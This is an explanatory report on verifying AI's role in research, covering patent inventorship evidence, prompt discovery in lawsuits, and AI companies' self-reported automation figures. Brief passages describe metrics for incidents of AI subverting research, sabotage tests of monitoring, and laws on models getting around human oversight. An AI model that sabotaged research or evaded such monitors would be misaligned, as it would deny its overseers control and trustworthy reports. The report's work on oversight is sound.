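Rewards for informants can work for AI disclosure only where someone other than the person hiding AI's role knows about it. At a drug company, a dozen people may have seen the model's output, but a chemist who worked alone with a chatbot at home has no colleague who could report it. As AI systems replace research staff, laboratories will have fewer potential informants.

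### The regimes compared

The effects below come from very different kinds of evidence, and only the Danish and Gujarati figures come from randomized experiments.

| Regime | Mechanism | Measured effect | What would have to hold for AI's role in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish income tax | Employers and banks report the same income | About 0.3% of third-party-reported income undeclared, against roughly 40% of self-reported income | An outsider keeps an accurate record that covers the human's work as well as the AI's |
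| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and a bonus for accuracy | False reports of compliance down about 80%; pollution down 0.21 standard deviations | Enough independent auditors, and preserved records from which two of them would reach similar answers |
| US clinical trial reporting | Large fines that the FDA has not imposed, plus warnings | Results missing for 36% of due trials in 2019 and 29.6% in the FDA's 2026 analysis | A list of who owes a report, and a separate check on whether it is true |
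| EPA audit policy | Reduced fines for companies that report and fix violations | Self-reporters later complied better, but many disclosures were minor | The reporter can still correct the problem, and inspections make silence risky |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Confidential reports to NASA and limited immunity | Around 100,000 reports a year; no measure of how many incidents go unreported | A neutral recipient, and a use for reports without names |
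| False Claims Act | Informants share what the government recovers | Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds, against 14% elsewhere | Public money is at stake, the rule is clear, and an insider knows the truth |
| SEC whistleblower program | Informants receive 10–30% of large sanctions | Accounting fraud down about 12–22% at newly exposed companies | The misstatement reaches investors and is serious enough for sanctions above $1 million |

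## What evidence can show how much an AI contributed?

Whether an auditor can find out who designed a molecule depends on what people recorded at the time and who kept the records. Patent courts have dealt with this problem for more than a century, because inventors have often had reasons to misremember or lie about when they had an idea.

### Why an inventor's word isn't enough

US courts don't accept an inventor's testimony about conception unless other evidence corroborates it, such as a dated document or testimony from a colleague who heard about the idea at the time. Judges weigh all the evidence together and don't require separate proof of every detail.

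Ordinary records, such as emails, can be enough evidence. Marc Selner and Bradley Burnham worked together on a wound ointment and then filed competing patent applications. They disputed who had thought of heating two ingredients separately, to different temperatures, so that they would stay mixed without an emulsifier. According to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Corrects PTAB's Inventorship Analysis in First Appeal of AIA Derivation Proceeding* (2025), both men proved that they had the idea on the same day, but emails showed that Selner had it about three hours earlier. This settled the matter because he only had to show that he hadn't taken the idea from Burnham. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit accepted the emails as corroboration although Selner had written them himself, partly because their timestamps did not depend on his word.

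The corroboration rule probably does less to expose undisclosed AI use than it first seems, because it mainly burdens people who have to prove something, such as an omitted colleague who wants to be added to a patent. The inventors listed on a patent are presumed correct, so a chemist already named on it may not have to corroborate anything until a challenger produces evidence that a model designed the molecule.

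Inventors have traditionally relied on dated notebooks as evidence, but they can forge them. The Federal Circuit's *Aptix Corporation v. Quickturn Design Systems, Inc.* (2001) describes how Amr Mohsen, the founder of a circuit-board company, supported a lawsuit with notebooks supposedly from 1988 and 1989. His opponent got a copy of the 1989 notebook from his patent lawyers, and it lacked much of the text and many of the diagrams in the version he used in the lawsuit. A diary that mentioned the notebooks contained ink that nobody manufactured until 1994. The 1988 notebook had five places where Mohsen had written "1998" and then changed it. The courts threw out his company's lawsuit and made it pay the other side's legal fees. But the Federal Circuit left the patent enforceable because he had deceived the trial court, not the patent office.

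Ink dating can't expose a forged text file, but the copy at the law firm would have exposed a digital forgery just as well, because Mohsen couldn't alter it. Laboratories can get much the same protection from a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone edits even one letter. A laboratory could send each day's fingerprints to an outside service without revealing the files. This would prove that nobody had changed a file since that day, but not that the file was true when written or that the laboratory had fingerprinted all its files.

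### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it | How people lose or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the chemist asked for and what the model supplied | The chemist, and often the AI provider | Software deletes them automatically, or the chemist deletes a chat and stages a more flattering one |
| Version history | How the molecule changed after the model proposed it | The laboratory | The chemist retypes the model's structure as a new idea, or resets the computer's clock |
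| Dated notebook | What the chemist had in mind, and when | The chemist | The chemist backdates entries or never writes any |
| Computing bill | That somebody used a model, when, and how heavily | The cloud company and the laboratory's accountants | Staff use a personal account, or run the model on the laboratory's own computers |
| Provider's log | The same as prompts and outputs, in a copy the chemist can't edit | The AI provider | The provider deletes it on schedule |
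| Interview | How well the chemist understands the molecule and can explain the choices behind it | Nobody, until someone conducts it | The chemist forgets, or rehearses |

Prompts and outputs are the closest thing to a record of who supplied which idea, but they leave out whatever a researcher thought and didn't type. A chemist might spend a year working out what shape of molecule would fit a protein, then ask the model one short question. Someone who read only the chat would give the chemist too little credit. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises inventors to write down their design choices before they run the AI, and afterward to note why they selected or changed an output. The earlier notes are much better evidence, because the inventor can't have copied them from the output. Reasons for a selection are easy to invent later,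 and a chatbot can write convincing ones in seconds. Records written by an AI system, including its accounts of its own work, need independent checking.

Trattner (2026) makes a similar proposal for science in general in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*. Journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. A short record kept during the work would let others check those choices, but most researchers don't seem to keep one. In *On Phantom Limbs, New and Old*, Scheinfeldt (2026) repeats Dan Cohen's warning that the prompts and instruction files behind AI-assisted scholarship are not published or saved.

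Even a complete history of the work may not settle who deserves credit. Zhou (2026), in *Who Shaped What?*, asked 20 people to edit images with an AI, mark which contributions were theirs, and then look at a map of the editing history. The map helped them remember what had happened but didn't always change whom they credited. They tended to credit themselves for directing the changes and the AI for determining the visual details. A chemist who assigned credit this way could have trouble getting a patent, because the patent claims the details of the molecule, down to the individual atoms.

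Interviews have the same problem. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Pavlick, 2026) reports a survey in which people felt that work was their own if they had led it, gone through several rounds or rewritten the result. Some felt strong ownership of work they could not have done without AI. Whether they would disclose the AI often had little to do with this feeling and more to do with community norms and fear of losing credit. An auditor who asks a chemist "Was this your idea?" will therefore mostly learn how the chemist feels about it. The auditor would do better to ask why a molecule has a particular ring and what the chemist tried first, then compare the answers with the logs.

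### A timeline for the molecule

Suppose the chemist's file contains these entries.

| Date | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 9:00 | "We need something that blocks this protein" | Notebook |
| March 3, 9:20 | The chemist types "Find a treatment that blocks this protein", and the model returns 300 structures | Chat log |
| March 6 | The chemist picks structure 41 and tells a colleague why | Email |
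| March 20 | Structure 41 blocks the protein but also harms heart cells | Test results |
| March 27 | The chemist sketches a change to one end of the molecule that should protect the heart | Notebook, with a fingerprint held by an outside service |
| April 10 | The changed molecule, 41b, blocks the protein and spares the heart cells | Test results |

If the patent claims structure 41, this file weakens the chemist's claim to have invented it. Before 9:20 on March 3, the chemist had only a goal, and current US guidance requires a specific solution for conception, as Morgan Lewis explains. The chemist could still argue that conception happened later, when somebody made the compound and saw that it worked, but the structure came from the model.

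The same file is also useful evidence if the patent claims 41b, because the sketch predates the successful test and records a particular change and the reason for it. An auditor would still have to check the chat log for March 20 to 27, in case the change came from the model and the chemist copied it into the notebook.

Now suppose the notebook entry for March 3 was a drawing of structure 41 with one position left open and four chemical groups that might go there. The chemist asked the model which of the four would bind best, and it picked the third. The chemist already had a definite idea of all four molecules, so the model did roughly what NIH did for AZT when it tested somebody else's idea. The evidence from this specific prompt suggests that the chemist conceived structure 41, whereas the evidence from the general prompt suggests that no human did. The compound and the application are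 the same in both cases, and the application names the chemist as the inventor without mentioning the model.

### Testing the patent offices

Many real prompts fall somewhere between these two, and people disagree about them. In August 2024, Shchetynin, Usta and Khan described six hypothetical cases to 23 people who worked on intellectual property or AI (*Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, 2026). In the first, a researcher asked ChatGPT to write patent claims for a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible. Sixteen people thought the researcher did not qualify as an inventor, and four thought the researcher did. In the second, the researcher also asked for a single frame with a folding fork and folding rear supports, and eight people said no, seven said yes and eight were neutral. In another case, someone had chosen the parameters for a simulation of an air disinfection device, and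 15 of the 23 accepted that person as an inventor.

A survey doesn't bind anyone, so Shchetynin and colleagues propose a larger experiment to produce actual rulings. A group of companies, universities or public bodies would

1. create a set of patentable inventions with different amounts of human and AI involvement;
2. apply for patents on them in several countries, explaining in each application what the people did and what the AI did;
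3. appeal when an office refuses an application; and
4. work out from the decisions how much human involvement is enough.

In the strict version, each invention gets a score from 0 to 1 for the human share. Suppose five inventions score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If an office refuses the first two and grants the others, its threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The group would have to repeat the exercise for each field of technology. A broad version varies the field and the way people use AI, which covers more cases but locates the threshold less exactly. Shchetynin and colleagues prefer to combine the two.

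The scores are the weakest part of the plan. They rate human contribution on a single scale, but people can do most of the labor on a molecule while an AI supplies most of the ideas. If two offices disagreed about an invention with a score of 0.5, they might be counting different kinds of contribution.

The patent offices might also avoid the question. In November 2024, Henry Perritt asked ChatGPT to design an AI system that searches for products that infringe a patent. He filed a patent application with a declaration of how he had used AI. In March 2025, the examiner issued a final rejection, finding the invention obvious and the subject matter ineligible, but didn't object to the inventorship. Perritt may have contributed enough to satisfy the examiner, or the examiner may not have considered the point, since the USPTO was already reviewing its AI policies. The European Patent Office doesn't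 check whether a named inventor is the right one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2024 that an applicant can name a person as the inventor even if an AI generated the invention. If an office accepts every application that names a human, nobody has anything to appeal, and the experiment produces no case law there.

The experiment could still show how much an honest account hurts an applicant at each office, which nobody has measured. It couldn't show whether ordinary applicants tell the truth, because the people running it would have no reason to lie. But they would know what the AI had done, so auditors could practice on their inventions. If several auditors separately read the same logs and reached very different answers, there would be little point in ordering audits of AI use.

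### When an opponent demands the prompts

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests, unless a privilege protects them or the request is out of proportion to the case. Courts have begun to treat prompts like any other document.

The clearest recent example comes from a lawsuit against Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, brought by the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group. The group's expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, and her research assistant used an AI model to pick out which of Shell's documents were worth reading. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the group to produce the prompts, because choosing the documents was part of Oreskes's methodology. The two sides had agreed to protect experts' "notes, drafts, or communications", but the judge did not think this clearly covered prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure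 of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) called the order apparently the first of its kind from a federal court. In November a district judge upheld the order. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), he added that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, which an expert's report must disclose in any case.

The assistant had not kept a complete log, and Alston & Bird report that Shell's side argued for sanctions because of it. HaystackID's *Court Issues Production Order for AI Search Prompts* explains that the magistrate judge also warned that he might punish the group if it falsely denied having prompts.

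Courts are less willing to order disclosure when the prompts have little to do with the dispute. In September 2025 a New York court refused to make The New York Times give OpenAI the prompts from the newspaper's internal AI tool. The court found that the prompts were irrelevant to the main copyright issues, and that reviewing tens of thousands of entries would have been disproportionate anyway (Arnold & Porter, 2025). A rival who says that an AI invented the chemist's molecule would have a much stronger case for seeing the prompts, since they are probably the best evidence on that point.

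The chemist could try to claim a privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge ruled that neither protected about 31 documents recording a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude (HSF Kramer, 2026). A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another judge had protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI material, remarking that AI programs "are tools, not persons" (Paul, Weiss). A Colorado court protected another self-represented party's material in March, according to Bean Kinney.

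These rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a person without a lawyer is doing the work a lawyer would otherwise do. Arnold & Porter (2026) conclude that generative AI "neither confers protection nor automatically destroys it" and that courts are asking their usual questions in a new setting.

None of this helps the chemist much. Asking for molecules isn't seeking legal advice, and the chemist did it years before any lawsuit. The prompts a patent lawyer uses to draft the application are more likely to be protected, though Baker Donelson expects challengers to ask for those too. The most damaging prompt might be one the chemist types later, such as "Did I really invent this?" Under the reasoning in *Heppner*, a rival could probably read it. Using a private company chatbot might not prevent that. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*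 (2026) argues that the reasoning extends to some business-grade services.

### Why a company might prefer to keep nothing

The chemist's file supports the patent on 41b but undermines the patent on structure 41. A company has to decide what to keep before it knows which molecule will become the drug, so it can't save only the helpful entries.

Keeping few records can protect a patent, because a challenger has to prove that the named inventor didn't conceive the invention. But the law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *AI-assisted inventions*, warns that an owner who saved no prompts may be unable to show what the human contributed, and that opponents will use digital forensics to recover old prompts. This warning should persuade a company to keep good records if its chemists do the inventing, but it is less persuasive if AI models do most of it, because the records would then mainly help the challenger.

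The law against destroying evidence only partly protects records of AI use. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant files, and a court can punish it for deleting them. Before then, it can usually delete chats routinely after 30 days. A generic manufacturer might not challenge a drug patent until ten years after a chemist prompted the AI, when the chat may already be gone.

### Could AI providers report on their customers?

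Danes hide almost none of their wages from the tax office because their employers report them. An AI provider is the closest equivalent to the employer because it has its own copy of a chemist's prompts, which the chemist can't edit.

Courts have already ordered an AI provider to keep and produce users' chat logs. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company had to preserve even ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. In December 2025 a judge ordered it to produce millions of logs with the users' identities removed (National Law Review). Another judge affirmed the order, which covered about 20 million logs, the next month. Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* argues that patent challengers may be able to use such logs too, and notes that Anthropic and Google also retain prompts. In a New York case in June 2026, one party subpoenaed OpenAI directly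 for an opponent's prompts.

Removing names from the chats worked in the copyright case because the publishers only needed to know what ChatGPT reproduced. But a patent challenger needs a particular chemist's chats, with the name attached.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem for patents than for wage reporting. A wage report is little more than a number, while the log of a drug project might contain the company's targets, its failed candidates and its plans for the next drug. Few companies would use an AI provider that sent all this to the patent office. The provider could report much less, for example that an account used a molecule-design model on certain dates, but that wouldn't show who had the idea.

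As a compromise, the provider might keep a fingerprint of each session's log while the chemist keeps the log itself. In a dispute, the chemist would have to produce the log, and a court could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had edited it. The chemist could still claim to have lost the log, but this would look suspicious because the court would know it had existed.

Any such system depends on how long providers keep their records. Some delete chats automatically, and some business customers can arrange for the provider to store nothing. McDonald Hopkins recommends contracts that require the provider to keep session data for the life of the patent, which can be 20 years from filing. Companies may well ask for this if they want to prove their chemists' contributions, but they won't if they have something to hide.

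Open-weight models raise the hardest objection to answer. Anyone can download these models, so a drug company can run one on its own computers without any provider seeing the prompts. Many drug companies have the equipment for this and already prefer to keep their research in-house. If only commercial AI services had to report, the companies most anxious to conceal AI's role could switch to a model they run themselves.

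## What do AI companies report about AI in their own research?

AI companies run their models on their own computers, so outsiders rely mainly on figures the companies publish about themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed figures since June 2026, but the two companies count different things.

### What the published figures count

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90 percent or more. According to a footnote, their estimates included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines that reached production and that the company could trace to Claude. Other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. The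 Decoder's headline about the report put the share at over 90 percent, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* used the lower figure.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure the code's quality. *My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-written code as generally sloppier, less reliable and less well understood than code engineers write themselves. Many Anthropic staff thought the same of Claude's code in late 2025, but thought it had roughly caught up by mid-2026.

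In September, Anthropic tried to measure AI's role in its research work as a whole. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright, uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the result.

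By August, AI "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. 杨 explains in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that "AI leads" means a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

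The rise from 1 to 26 percent may exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. A task counts only when AI's role is rated "leads" rather than "collaborates", so a modest improvement across many tasks just below that threshold can produce a large jump. Anthropic also used its own models to rate its models' contributions. If the rating model overstates those contributions, the 26 percent figure is too high, and an outsider would need the underlying task records to check.

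OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead counts how long agents run, meaning AI systems that work through a task by themselves. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that agents started by other agents count too, so a researcher who has ten agents running for two and a half hours uses about three agent-workdays.

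This total doesn't depend on whether the agents achieve anything. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nevertheless wrote in *Fortune* that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day people work. The investor Tunguz compared it to paying for a second and a third shift, which seems more accurate. If a new model did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.5, even though AI contributed just as much.

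OpenAI's other figures make AI's role look smaller. High-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

Google has said less about its use of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 statement by Google's parent company that half of Google's new code is AI-generated, but that figure covers all software, most of which has nothing to do with AI research. The paper also quotes Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". An outsider would want to know how much Google uses AI for each task. Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI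 gave METR (2026) nonpublic information about how they use AI internally, but Meta doesn't seem to have published any comparable figure.

### One month's work, five AI shares

Suppose ten researchers at an AI company spend 20 working days improving a training method. The numbers below are invented, though three of the shares are close to figures Anthropic and OpenAI have reported.

| What someone counts | People | AI | AI's share |
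|---|---|---|---|
| Text written, in tokens (the word fragments that models process) | 1 million | 2 billion | over 99.9% |
| Lines of merged code | 15,000 | 85,000 | 85% |
| Working time, in eight-hour days | 200 | 620 | 76% |
| Tasks, by whether AI led them | 37 | 13 | 26% |
| Decisions about what to try, expand or drop | 19 | 1 | 5% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these rows, so it could tell investors that AI writes 85 percent of its code and a regulator that people make 95 percent of its decisions.

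It could also move most of the shares without changing how much AI contributed. Wordier code raises the second row, agents that run all night without finding anything raise the third, and splitting one AI-led task into five raises the fourth. The last row can easily be too low, because a researcher who approves an AI's recommendation unchanged still counts as the person who decided.

None of the rows shows how much AI sped up the work. If the same team would have needed 30 days without AI, it worked 1.5 times as fast with it, but the 30 days can only be an estimate because nobody also did the project without AI.

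### Fourteen measures, some easy to flatter

In March 2026, before most of these figures came out, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Five come from experiments on AI models, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work, and four from facts about the organization, such as its headcount. The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work.

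The table lists nine of them. The last column gives weaknesses that Chan and colleagues describe, along with some that follow from how each figure is made.

| Metric | How easy to collect | How a company could improve its figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Easy; companies already publish many | Train on similar tasks, or leave out weak results |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Easy | Ask a vague question, or ask enthusiastic teams |
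| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Fairly hard; the company must first define them | Let staff describe AI's recommendations as background |
| How researchers spend their time, recorded by software | Moderate; staff may object to the tracking | Choose convenient categories |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Fairly hard | Define "defect" narrowly, or check less |
| Incidents in which AI subverted the research | Fairly hard; needs monitoring systems | Look for fewer of them |
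| Number and seniority of researchers | Fairly easy | Change who counts as a researcher |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Fairly easy | Move costs between budgets |
| A list of what AI may do without human approval | Fairly easy | Write stricter rules than staff follow |

The subversion metric could penalize honest companies. If two companies each have 100 subversion incidents, and one detects 60 while the other detects 10, the more careful company looks six times as dangerous. Incident counts should therefore be reported with a measure of how well the company detects incidents. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this by having testers tell an AI to sabotage research in a controlled setting and record how often the company's monitoring catches it.

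Headcount is harder to fake because outsiders can estimate it from job listings and LinkedIn profiles, but it is difficult to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect that companies could keep hiring while they automate, because people become more valuable as long as some essential tasks still need them. A company that doubled its research staff could therefore have automated more of its research than one that just laid off a third of its staff.

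Using several metrics together, as Chan and colleagues recommend, would make lying harder. A company that wanted to hide extensive automation would have to adjust its time records, computing budget and permission lists so that they all matched, and more employees would have to know about the deception.

Anthropic's September report includes figures close to two of these metrics. In one week of July, about 6 percent of the company's computing for AI research went to safety work. Its online monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its agents made in August. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model, so 6 percent of the computing could represent a larger share of the effort. The blocking rate omits whatever the monitor missed, so it isn't an error rate.

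### Can staff tell how much AI helps?

Asking researchers is the easiest way to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, the number missing from the example above. The main reason to distrust their answers is METR's early-2025 trial, which took tasks from 16 open-source developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

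The slowdown no longer applies, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. It is less clear whether people have become better at judging AI's effect, and the best way to check, another trial like the first, is disappearing. According to Kwa, METR could not run one because developers had come to want AI so much. Kwa takes this as a sign that the real benefit had become large. That is probably right, though the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

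Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work, which people tend to confuse. The median respondent said AI had made the work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording.

Both answers can be true. Suppose a researcher without AI completes four analyses in a month, one a week. With AI, the researcher completes five, plus an interactive dashboard that would have taken three weeks to build by hand. All of that would have taken eight weeks without AI, so the researcher is twice as fast. But hardly anyone needs the dashboard, so the month's work is worth only about 25 percent more.

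Even the answers about value may be too high. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial that found a slowdown, gave lower estimates than any other group. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of that trial. They may have been right, since they were mostly different people doing different work.

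The survey also has sampling problems, since only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded and many of the other respondents came from its staff's networks. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers before individual contributors.

### The fourfold claim

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The card cited a staff survey that put the productivity gain from AI at about four times. Anthropic said it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience.

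Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside could tell what "four times" meant. Redwood, an AI safety research group, distinguished four possible meanings:

1. AI helps as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.
2. AI helps as much as if the company had four times as many equally skilled employees.
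3. Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
4. AI does some large fraction of the work, such as three quarters of it.

The first claim is the strongest. Four times as many employees would have to coordinate and would sometimes duplicate work, so they would achieve less than the same people working four times as fast. The third claim has the same problem as the dashboard example, because last week's work included things nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

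Redwood's rough guess for the first meaning was about 1.55 times. Redwood wrote that if the true figure were four times, its median estimate of the time until AI could automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3. The vague survey question therefore hid a disagreement about how soon AI companies might reach that milestone.

To estimate how much a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress, Redwood starts with the formula Kwa used, which gives labor a weight of 0.55. Four to the power 0.55 is about 2.15, so algorithms would improve 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood credits only two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the remaining third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't supply. Overall progress would therefore speed up by a factor of ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75. With Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold gain in labor, the same calculation gives a factor of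 about 1.2.

These results depend heavily on the weight given to labor, for which Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.3 times as fast with a weight of 0.3 and about 2.1 times as fast with 0.7. The difference matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold when it assesses the risks from automated research. Anthropic said that staff would need a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed to reach that threshold, which would be about fortyfold. By Redwood's central estimate, a little over fivefold would be enough.

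Anthropic's June report describes a March survey of 130 employees across its research teams. The survey asked how much more they produced with AI than they would have without it, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude most work that people took on only because they had AI, such as unnecessary dashboards. Anthropic said the true gain was probably somewhat less than fourfold, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cited METR's research on overestimates.

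The code figures provide a rough check that doesn't depend on impressions. Kwa's central estimate, based on Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code, was a gain of around 2.5 times per researcher, which is between Redwood's guess and the staff's. This could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Correcting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to about two times. But Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic.

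Redwood wanted future reports to include the exact question, how long people spent answering it, and what the company's leaders believe. Ideally, an outsider would run the survey. Redwood would also prefer to survey employees who understand the definitions and are interested in AI forecasting, rather than a representative sample. Surveying these employees would reduce confusion, but they may be more likely than their colleagues to expect rapid progress, so reporting a representative sample's answers as well would be useful.

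### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

Large figures help a company sell its products. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay on how businesses can take on more work and how customers can spend more on its services. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public when its June report came out, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong test results to publish them for marketing and recruiting, and companies with weak ones to publish selectively.

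A company can also exaggerate through its choice of examples. METR (2026) noted in July that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased toward successes. In June, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude models and researchers each proposed the next step in a research session. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64 percent of the time, but Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher was about to take a detour. Where the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic disclosed both results, but put the second in a footnote.

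Safety thresholds give companies a reason to report small figures. In April Anthropic said AI's effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling, and in August it said its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This doesn't contradict the staff survey, since even a true fourfold gain could leave progress just below the threshold. But a company that sets the threshold, chooses the measure and does the measuring has a lot of room to report a figure below it.

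The evidence for such judgments can also be thin. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its model could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests.

Companies may also fear public alarm or new regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that evidence that AI works better alone than with people could raise fears of unemployment or of AI progress that nobody can control. Individual researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Detailed figures could also help rivals. For this reason, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October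 2026* (2026). That outside study put the pace of development at about twice that of a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

AI companies may overstate or understate AI's role in their own research, depending on the figure and its audience. This makes their reports harder to adjust for than a patent application in which a chemist is suspected of hiding AI's role, where the reader knows to adjust upward. A claim that AI wrote 80 percent of a company's code is more likely to be an overstatement if it appears in a report that investors will read, while a statement that the pace of progress has not doubled is more likely to understate the speedup.

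### Disclosure or advertising?

Some readers treat the disclosures mainly as promotion. When OpenAI published its September post, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, remarked that it was apparently "RSI day" at the company, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. "I think it's their new AGI", Willison added, referring to artificial general intelligence, a goal AI companies have long advertised. In October 2025 a reader of the Redwood Research blog thought it useful to check claims about AI's share of Anthropic's code, partly to learn how far its chief executive was "being hype-y". The blog post had argued that even a true 90 percent share would probably make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code.

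OpenAI's announcement that it had built an "automated research intern" deserves some of this suspicion. The company set the goal itself in autumn 2025, with a deadline of September 2026, and then used its own measurements to decide that it had succeeded.

But the reports include details that a pure advertisement would leave out. OpenAI published how often people had to step in, and noted that its researchers may have run more experiments partly because they had more computing power. Anthropic called the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. It also said that slowing AI development would probably be good for the world if it could be done effectively. A skeptic could reply that warning people about a product's power also advertises it. Even so, when a company publishes its definitions, critics can use them to correct its headline claims,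 as Kwa did with Anthropic's code figure.

OpenAI says that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress toward recursive self-improvement. This may be sincere, but it also suits OpenAI, which already publishes such figures, because a requirement would bind competitors that don't. In their September paper, Chan, Winter and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic executive, call the current voluntary reporting "incomplete and uneven" and suggest that governments consider requiring standardized indicators. Without a common standard, OpenAI could keep reporting agent-workdays and Google the share of its new code generated by AI, and nobody could tell from the two figures which company had automated more of its research.

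## What does the law require of AI companies, and who checks?

No law requires OpenAI and Google to report the same measure of AI's part in their research. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have rules on internal deployment (a company's use of its own AI models for its own work), but legislators designed them to prevent catastrophes. A company has to explain how it handles catastrophic risk, which it can do without revealing how much of its research AI does.

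### Three sets of rules

California's *SB 53* became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months or, as PolicyRisk notes, on another schedule the company sets out in writing.

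Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal models confidential instead of public.

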